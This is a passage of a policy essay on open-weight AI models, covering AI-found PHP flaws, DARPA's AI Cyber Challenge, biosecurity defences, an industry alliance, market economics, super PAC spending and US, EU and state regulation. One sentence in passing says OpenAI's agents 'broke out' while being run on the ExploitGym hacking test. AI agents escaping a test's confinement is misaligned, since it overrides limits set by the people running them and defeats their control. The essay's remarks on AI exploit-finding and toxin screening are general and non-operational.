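These are good reasons for a company to keep an open model in reserve, if it can afford the hardware. But the model does not have to be among the most capable. GLM-5.2 was significantly worse at hacking than the best closed models when it came out, and it could still make sense of the log. Hugging Face's experience therefore supports publishing good models more than publishing the very best ones.

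### PHP's emergency fixes

The repair of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, shows all three steps of the race. Most of this timeline comes from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds much of the language's development.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer finds the first signs of a memory fault, but nobody can show how to exploit it, and work on a fix repeatedly stalls |
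| 30 July 2026 | Calif, a security firm, begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying fault |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack |
| 20 October | The identification numbers of the two flaws leak |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |

Closed models helped find the flaws. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI funded, and Wiz used the same model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif said it used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos apparently did not reveal how serious the fault was.

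Calif took 12 days to turn an old suspicion into a working attack, and the fix took another 71 days. The flaw was in code that nearly every request to a PHP website uses, and every possible fix risked breaking or slowing other software. The foundation called the earlier delay "a structural failure" and blamed it on a staff shortage and a rule that the security team had to reach consensus.

AI also gave the people writing fixes more reports to read. Between 1 July and the October release, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team is a small group of volunteers and contractors, and that one of them has to read and check each report before deciding on it.

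Installation was slower still. The team had shared the fixes confidentially with the largest web hosts before the public release, but millions of sites and servers still lacked them nine days after it, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. Many may never get them. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions receive no official fix, so their owners must first upgrade to a newer version. One of the October fixes was also incomplete, and the PHP project had to correct it in November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

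The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not happen. Whittaker credits the secrecy, which largely held, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. It was still a narrow escape, because attackers first tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The second explanation is plausible, since three groups of defenders had found the same flaw within two weeks of one another.

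An open model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol might have made this worse by letting attackers look for the flaws without filters while the fix was ten weeks away. It would also have let more volunteers examine the code, but PHP already had more reports than its security team could easily handle, and it lacked people to write, test and distribute repairs.

The PHP Foundation got better tools without open weights. It used Mythos for the scan and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak programme for defenders with few resources. But PHP is one of the most important pieces of software in the world, so its experience doesn't show that obscure projects would get the same attention.

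### How much of the repair AI can do

If AI could write reliable fixes as well as find flaws, the second step would get shorter too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to search 54 million lines of code for flaws the organisers had planted and repair them without human help.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
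|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 77% (54 of 70) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 61% (43 of 70) |

The finalists' systems repaired about four in five of the planted flaws they found, at an average cost of roughly $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 repairs for real flaws. AI has improved a great deal since then, so newer systems should do better.

Attackers have a harder task in one respect, because they have to turn a flaw into a working attack. In the original paper on ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its agents broke out, the best result was from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 157 of 898 real flaws, or 17%, a figure Willison quotes. The gap between this and DARPA's 61% is weak evidence that defenders have the advantage, because the two tests used different software and models, and real flaws are often harder to work with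 than planted ones. Defenders also have to repair every flaw that matters, since an attacker needs only one success.

In the DARPA contest, a repair passed if it removed the flaw and the program still worked in the organisers' tests. The contest could not test the work that delayed PHP's developers, who had to worry about breaking thousands of other people's programs and then had to get the repair onto millions of machines.

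The contest isn't strong evidence for open weights either. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given the teams access to closed models.

### Biology

Amodei claims that biology favours attackers because vaccines take years, and his example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid vaccine programme. In his account, attackers and defenders are in the same race, but the defenders' last step is much slower.

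The history of those vaccines mostly supports him. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing it and making the first doses took until December. Every American adult could get a vaccine by the following April, while many people in poor countries waited far longer. The fastest vaccine rollout so far therefore took a little over a year in a rich country and several years worldwide.

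AI can speed up the design of vaccines, but design was already the fastest step. Testing, manufacturing and administering them took most of the time, and AI helps less with those. Meanwhile, a virus spreads by itself, and if infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month. The owner of a vulnerable server can disconnect it while waiting for a fix, as British and EU security agencies advised during the PHP emergency, but a society can't isolate its people for long while waiting for a vaccine.

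Amodei's argument about attackers is weaker. An attacker still has to do skilled laboratory work, and a high score on a written test doesn't show how much a model helps with that. But if defenders take a year or more to respond, models would have to help attackers only modestly for his conclusion to hold.

The best answer to him is to build defences before an attack, so that most of the slow work is already done. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, proposed such a plan in 2022 in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. Three of the measures he and other researchers favour would help against many diseases.

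**Screening synthetic DNA.** Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. This works whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. Its main weakness is that some suppliers don't screen. The US government's 2024 standards covered only purchases made with federal research money. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-altered versions of known toxins could also get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update was fairly quick to install because few suppliers make such software, whereas a fix for PHP has to reach millions of server owners.

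**Early detection.** Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage, or in samples from travellers, and look for anything that is growing quickly. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak two weeks sooner means that the response begins with

2^(14/3) ≈ 25

times fewer infections.

Air filters and far-UVC lamps act even on airborne germs that nobody has identified. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, an outbreak stops growing once these measures prevent a share 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is two-thirds when *R* is 3. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps cut the level of an airborne bacterium by more than 98%. Conditions in ordinary buildings are less controlled, and people standing close together can infect each other before the air between them is clean.

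Together these measures could shift the balance substantially toward defenders, but a country would need years to install enough of them, and most have barely started. Screening would also be less effective if Amodei is right that "widely available materials" are enough for an attack.

Defences such as air filters are not an argument for open models either, since they work equally well whoever holds the model weights. The "delay" in Esvelt's title includes a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic. He aims to keep dangerous knowledge scarce, which is easier with closed models and vetted users. Vetting is also more practical in biology than in computer security, because far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous viruses than with protecting a website.

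### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, took the Hugging Face break-in as its founding example. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 inaugural partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and security companies such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, although Wiz is. The members want every defender to have advanced open tools that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, but say the world needs closed models too.

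Their first contributions include:

- models, weights and data from Nvidia, along with a framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace
- a Microsoft system in which several specialised agents look for flaws, debate them and prove which ones are exploitable
- work by HPE on a way to verify the identity of AI agents before they can reach a company's resources
- digitally signed patches from IBM and Red Hat
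- Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for storing weights so that opening the file cannot run hidden code

SpaceXAI has published the code of its Grok Build programming agent and plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. Some of this work is older than the alliance, and most of it is software that surrounds a model. It is useful, particularly the signed patches, which could make it safer to install fixes quickly. But much of it would work just as well with a closed model, so it doesn't support the alliance's claim that open models are "essential" for cybersecurity.

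The members asked governments to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and to avoid blanket restrictions on the most advanced open systems. They also wanted public and private investment in shared datasets, evaluation methods and attack simulators. The call for investment is the strongest part of the statement, because shared tests and tools could help small projects that no company's access programme reaches.

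The alliance's argument about risk is weaker. Its members acknowledge that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards, but answer that these risks "are not unique to open systems". Mozilla's signers said much the same in 2023, but this doesn't show that the risks are equal. The alliance also claims more about the Hugging Face case than Hugging Face did. It credits GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion", whereas Hugging Face described using the model to analyse the log, and separately listed closing the flaws and rebuilding its systems.

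On the day the alliance launched, Amodei disputed its premise without naming the group, and wanted mandatory tests to settle the matter. The alliance also calls for "rigorous evaluation" but does not propose making it mandatory or withholding models that do badly. Its statement never mentions biology, where calling every open model a defensive asset would be hardest to justify.

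## Open models, competition and the interests of the signers

The companies in Nvidia's alliance mainly made security arguments, but supporters of open models also make economic ones. They claim that open weights increase competition and that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors. Either claim could be true without the other, since a free model can push down prices in a tightly regulated market, and a rule that is expensive to follow can drive out small companies even where nobody publishes weights.

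### Entry costs, prices and suppliers

An open model lets a company start an AI business without paying to train a model from scratch. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Meta's, according to the research institute Stanford HAI. Governments also build on open models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclosed their method, 23 built at least partly on an open-weight model and 17 started from scratch.

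Open weights lower prices because many companies can sell the same model. Suppose a model costs $2 per million words to run. The developer of a closed model might charge $10 and put the other $8 towards training and profit. If the model is open and ten companies offer it, each can win customers by undercutting the rest, until the price is close to $2.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy paper for Andreessen Horowitz, cite an estimate that switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion. This hypothetical saving doesn't account for the effect on closed developers, who would have lost the income that pays for their next models if everybody had switched. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) describes the trade-off more modestly,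 as a lower price for about 90% of an American model's capability. That trade-off is worthwhile for summarising emails, but perhaps not for finding a rare fault in a bank's software.

Ramaswamy and Perault also collected figures on the spread of Chinese models. All three need some care.

| Figure | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|
| 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones | It leaves out everyone who builds only on closed models |
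| Chinese open models had up to 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025 | The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, which does not see what people type into ChatGPT. It is also a peak, not an average |
| Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026 | One company's computers may download the same model thousands of times |

The figures are good evidence that Chinese companies lead in open models, but they don't show that most of the world's AI use is Chinese.

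Open models also reduce dependence on one supplier. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-2026 because of a US Commerce Department order. Fortune (2026) reports that the department told Anthropic to stop offering its frontier models to anyone outside the United States. The order also covered foreign citizens inside the country, including Anthropic employees.

A company that switches to an open model might still depend on whoever makes the next version. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. Lawfare compares these models with the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia, for example, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. The comparison is a little unfair,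 because a downloaded model keeps working even if the supplier becomes hostile. But the model goes out of date within months, and the user then needs someone to supply a new one.

### Chips, data and distribution

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader objection in their 2024 *Nature* article "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They accepted that open models can make AI easier to examine, reuse and extend. But they argued that openness does not by itself spread power, because a few companies still control the other things an AI business needs. These include chips and data centres, large stores of data, the labour that prepares it, the software for building models, and the products through which most people use AI. A start-up that downloads a free model may still rent computers from Amazon and reach customers through an Apple or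 Google app store.

Publishing model weights will not close the gap in computing spending between the largest American and Chinese companies. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the richest AI companies in China, planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is about a ninth of that average.

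Still, Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the argument. Moonshot, the start-up that made it, has far fewer chips than the American giants, yet forced them to compete on price. Open weights do almost nothing about chips, but they increase competition between sellers of models and, slightly, between cloud companies. A hospital can move an open model to whichever cloud is cheapest, but it may be able to get a closed model from only one or two.

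Free models can also hurt competitors. A start-up that hopes to sell a mid-range model has to persuade customers to pay for something they can get for free. Competition authorities worry about large firms that sell below cost to drive out rivals and then raise prices. The danger is smaller with open weights, since nobody can start charging for a copy that users already have, but a firm could still drive out its rivals and keep its later models closed.

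### What a safety rule costs

The argument that rules entrench large firms depends on fixed costs, which are the same for every company. If a rule required each developer to spend $2 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers, that would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Exempting companies with budgets below $100 million would greatly reduce this disadvantage.

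| Developer's yearly budget | Share spent without an exemption | Share spent with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | 0 |
| $50 million | 4% | 0 |
| $110 million | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The rule would probably destroy the smallest company and barely inconvenience the largest if it had no exemption, but the exemption gives small companies a slight advantage. Anyone who says that a rule will crush start-ups should therefore say whether it applies to start-ups. The signers of Mozilla's 2023 statement and of the 2026 letter did not discuss this.

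Exemptions also have weaknesses. If the rule cost $50 million instead of $2 million, the company with a $110 million budget would lose 45% of it, and companies just below the threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing. A threshold based on computing power also applies to smaller companies over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years.

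A more serious problem is that an exempt start-up may rely on a model from a company that is not exempt. If Nvidia stops publishing weights because of a rule, the start-up loses its model even though it is exempt from that rule. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open weights would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

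Ramaswamy and Perault call some such rules "bans in disguise". For example, an open-source licence is permanent, so a law that required developers to revoke licences would in effect forbid open source. They also object to California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, because it would have made developers take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. They quote Ben Brooks, then at the model developer Stability AI, who compared this to "asking a paper company to monitor what its customers choose to write". The comparison suits a model that writes advertising copy, but it is poor for one that can explain how to make a virus more contagious, because paper doesn't give its users that knowledge.

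These complaints are about what open developers are able to do, whatever their budget, so exempting small developers would not answer them. It matters more whether the extra burden matches an extra danger. If open and closed versions of a model were equally risky, a rule that only the closed version could satisfy would be unfair, but if the open version were riskier, a good rule might need to burden it more.

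### The charge of regulatory capture

Two signers of Mozilla's statement thought the large companies wanted such rules for their own benefit. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting "regulatory capture of the AI industry". Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

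Geoffrey Hinton replied that he was a data point against Ng's theory, since he had left Google, one of the companies that supposedly gained from the fear, so that he could speak freely about the danger. Bengio, a university professor, doesn't fit the theory either. The licences that Altman proposed would have applied at the time to OpenAI and few others. They might still have kept newcomers out of the frontier, but not out of the rest of the market.

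LeCun and Ng had interests as well. LeCun's employer published weights, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups.

Companies' later behaviour is better evidence of their motives than speculation, and OpenAI's did not fit LeCun's theory that it wanted regulation to shield it from competition. On that theory OpenAI should have welcomed SB 1047, but it opposed the bill. By 2026 its president and some of its investors were paying for a campaign against state AI laws. Altman may have changed his mind about regulation, or may have wanted only mild federal rules.

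It fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic has kept asking for binding rules. Amodei's plan for mandatory tests would spare small companies but burden capable open models most, which undercut Anthropic's prices. Amodei may want the tests because these models are dangerous, because they compete with Anthropic, or both.

### Who gains from cheap models

Axios suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights. This is because chips and models are complements, products used together, like printers and ink. A customer with $100 to spend on AI has only $40 left for computing if the model costs $60, but can spend the full $100 on computing if the model is free.

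| Business | Effect of cheap, open models | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers, such as Nvidia | More people run models, so more chips are needed | Closed laboratories are also among the biggest buyers of chips |
| Cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon | They can charge for running models that somebody else paid to train | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon part of Anthropic |
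| Sellers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | They have to cut prices or offer something better | OpenAI has published some weights and signed the 2026 letter |
| Makers of business software | An important ingredient gets cheaper | Many of their products also use closed models |
| Investors in start-ups | Each company needs less money to begin | Some, including Andreessen Horowitz, also own shares in OpenAI |

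OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the 2026 letter appeared. Axios points out that cheap open models could reduce their profits just as investors were looking closely at them. It adds that restrictions on open models could also hurt the two companies, by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

*Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*, by Victoria Espinel, the head of the business software trade group BSA, asks governments to preserve customers' freedom to choose between open and closed models and to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". BSA's members buy models, so they benefit from having more sellers, whether open or closed models prevail.

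Investors have put large sums into open AI development. Reflection AI, which calls itself America's open frontier laboratory, raised $2 billion in October 2025 from backers including Nvidia, according to State of AI. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, written by a venture investor, argues that AI is "too dangerous to concentrate" rather than "too dangerous to distribute".

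A signer's financial interest doesn't refute the signer's argument. Nvidia profits when hospitals run open models, but the hospitals may benefit too. Interests matter most when other people have to take a company's word for something. It doesn't matter that investors like to quote the arithmetic of compliance costs, because anyone can check it. But few people outside Anthropic can check its count of Moonshot's fake accounts, so its rivalry with Moonshot is a good reason to seek independent confirmation.

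Statements against a company's interest deserve extra weight. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, yet it declined to use the July break-in to argue against safety filters on closed models. Amodei opposed a US ban on Chinese open models, even though a ban would bring his company more customers.

### Why companies give weights away, and why they stop

Training a frontier model costs a fortune, so a company that gives one away needs another way to benefit. Roughly, it should publish a model if

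gain to the rest of its business > profit it could make by selling access

Suppose publishing a model's weights is worth $300 million a year to a company, through publicity, recruits and free improvements from outside programmers. If the model is mediocre, selling access might bring in only $100 million, so the company should publish. If it is the best in the world, access might be worth $2 billion, and the company should keep the weights. This helps to explain why companies that are behind tend to publish and leaders tend not to, and why an open company can stop publishing once it succeeds.

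In "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unusually frank about how the company would benefit. Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little revenue. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had hurt Meta for years, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. He also hoped that if Llama became a standard, other people's tools and improvements would work with Meta's systems. He thought competition was so strong that Meta would not lose a large advantage by giving away any one model.

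A year later he was more guarded, writing in a July 2025 memo on "superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave safety as the reason. By then Meta was paying very high salaries to catch up with the leaders, and Chinese laboratories had used its earlier models to become its rivals. In 2026 it was reportedly preparing to sell its next generation of models only as a service. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the change as a "cautious recalibration". Meta has not given up on openness entirely. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) links to Meta's Muse Glimmer as an open model small enough for a personal device. The inequality predicts that a company in Meta's position would publish small models and sell large ones.

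Other companies had moved away from openness before Meta. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit committed to openness and wrote in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". Mistral began by publishing its models but kept the weights of Mistral Large private in early 2024. Both companies could give good reasons, but critics noticed that each became more closed once it had something valuable to sell.

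Chinese companies have had stronger reasons to publish. They have too few advanced chips to serve the world, and customers who run open weights supply their own. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Chinese government treats open weights as a hedge against American export controls, a way to build demand for Chinese chips, and a way to spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries.

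That support may be weakening. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, possibly including a ban on publishing them. On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). If officials count publication as deployment abroad, it would be harder for a Chinese company to publish its best model than to sell access to it.

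In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Vivek Chilukuri reads the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) had predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have expected a crackdown since January 2025 and the releases have continued. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights nearly three weeks after the draft, but the draft was not yet law, so this is only weak evidence that open releases will continue.

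If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, people could still use the ones they already have. But much of the competition described above comes from a handful of these companies, and it would fade as their published models aged. Businesses and governments that plan around free frontier models rely on a supply that a few executives and one ministry could end.

### Andreessen Horowitz's papers and political spending

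Andreessen Horowitz has done more than most investors to turn the case for open models into policy proposals. Ramaswamy and Perault want the US government to praise open models publicly, consider them fairly when it buys software, publish its own AI tools, and pay for shared computing power through a new National AI Competitiveness Institute. They cite a German fund that gave over €24.6 million to more than 60 open-source projects as a precedent for direct funding. The average grant, about €400,000, is enough to maintain a piece of software but far too little to train a frontier model.

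They want governments to punish harmful uses of AI without restricting its development. Developers of open models would not be liable for what other people did with their models. In most cases, the company that sold the final product would be responsible. This is simpler than the shared liability that Surman proposed to the Senate. It would work for a careless chatbot company but offers little protection against a criminal who runs a model at home.

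Ramaswamy and Perault also argue that official suspicion of open models after 2022 discouraged American developers and helped China take the lead. Meta's history suggests otherwise. It published its most important models in 2023 and 2024, when talk of licensing peaked. Zuckerberg's more guarded memo came in July 2025, the same month the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for more open models. Fear of regulation may have deterred smaller developers, but it does not explain why Meta, the largest American publisher of weights, retreated.

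Andreessen Horowitz has also spent heavily on elections. It is a main backer of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Open weights are at most a small part of that aim. The other large network, Public First, supports regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. The two economic interests in the dispute over open models thus opposed each other again in the midterms, although OpenAI's president was on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz.

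The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety bill and ran for Congress. According to an analysis of campaign records by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June, and said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

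Leading the Future became more cautious after that. Sledge (2026), in the Intercept analysis *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes this to a backlash in both parties. By 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, though it had reported $34 million in cash. It had also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that these transfers broke disclosure rules.

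Most Republicans whom the AI groups backed in November lost, including their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, the opposing network, called it a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The side that cryptocurrency and AI groups supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. In those races, $74.7 million of the groups' money had gone to losing candidates and $28.3 million to winning ones. AI groups had put little into close races, so most of the lost money probably came from cryptocurrency companies.

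The groups could still claim many victories, though White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that these came in races their candidates were always going to win. Spending on a safe seat doesn't change the result, but it may buy the gratitude of a legislator who will vote on AI laws.

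## What governments did with these demands

Neither the United States nor the European Union has imposed the ban on publishing model weights that most signers of the open letters feared. The US government did cut off access to two models in June 2026, but both were closed.

### Washington waits for evidence

In a 2023 order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about open weights. On 30 July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, recommended that the government monitor capable open models but not yet restrict them, after considering whether to restrict or promote their publication. Officials would gather evidence, compare it with risk thresholds set in advance, and keep enough expertise to act if a model crossed one. The agency thought there was too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently.

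The NTIA's call for monitoring was close to what Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology had requested four months earlier, including the use of marginal risk as the standard. The software trade group BSA also welcomed the report. But the monitoring still had to be carried out, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order within six months. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has since done part of the work by testing Chinese models. This falls short of the NTIA's proposal, which also called for deciding beforehand what results would justify a restriction.

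In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule did not apply to published weights, and it exempted a closed model if a better open one existed. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the rule "effectively dead on arrival". In May 2025, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it.

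Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. It argued that they could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", promised start-ups and academics better access to computing power, and left developers to decide whether to publish their models. However, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that a White House list of 15 critical technologies omits open-weight AI. The omission may mean little, since open weights are a way of releasing a technology, not a separate technology.

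### Where Europe's exemption ends

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, gives open models a partial exemption of the kind LAION had asked for. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. They are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data.

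The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models from the AI Act's open-source exemption if their licences allow only research or make large users negotiate separate terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, so those models have probably lost the exemption.

The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. Meta's Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10^25, exceeded that threshold. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid them to publish weights, but a developer that found a grave danger and knew that anyone could remove the safeguards would have trouble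 showing that it had reduced the risk.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses left the exemption for open models unchanged. Other governments have not copied the European approach. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish advanced models.

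### California's SB 1047

California came closest to making developers responsible for what other people do with published weights. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to test whether a model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

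Wiener adjusted the bill for open models but did not exempt them. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model became responsible for the result. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper changes, which was difficult for developers of open models because removing safeguards costs far less than $10 million.

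Mozilla (2024) published a letter of 8 August to Wiener, written with EleutherAI and the model platform Hugging Face. The three organisations supported the bill's aims and praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing service, but they had four main objections:

- The bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and defined this only as something less than certainty.
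- Developers could not responsibly certify what users would do. The maker of a word processor, they wrote, cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.
- A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have wide discretion over which models to cover from 2027, and start-ups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold.
- The definition of open-source AI left out models that developers publish with legal or technical limits on their use.

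The complaint about "reasonable assurance" was fair. The word processor comparison has the same weakness as Ben Brooks's paper company comparison, since neither product teaches anyone to do harm. The worry about start-ups left out the other half of the test, the cost threshold. As computing got cheaper, more training runs would have fallen below that threshold and outside the bill, so the law would have loosened over time.

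A week after the letter, Wiener accepted amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts routinely use, and dropped the Frontier Model Division and a criminal penalty. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, had warned that developers could go to jail, though the penalty applied only to people who lied to the state in sworn statements. Mozilla still opposed the bill when the legislature passed it at the end of August.

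Supporters argued that the bill turned companies' promises into legal duties. At a summit in Seoul that May, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had already agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits they had set themselves. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, and Anthropic wrote after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The argument for testing before release is strongest for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are public.

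Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Open source was not his main reason. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far below the bill's threshold. This supports Newsom's objection, but it is a better reason to test cheap models as well than to test none.

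### State laws that rely on disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They stressed transparency, and SB 53, California's next AI law, reflected their advice. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California |
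| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Could it block a release? | Yes | No | No |
| Exemption for open weights | No | No | No |

The act that New York's legislature originally passed would have forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that clause removed before she signed the act in December 2025.

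A developer of open models can comply with both laws fairly easily. It has to explain how it decides a model is safe to publish, and then follow that process. The revenue test spares nearly every start-up, which addresses the complaint about compliance costs. Incident reports will reveal less about open models than about closed ones. Surman had told the US Senate that all projects could be required to meet minimum criteria for release, but neither law sets such criteria.

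### The order against two closed models

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips.

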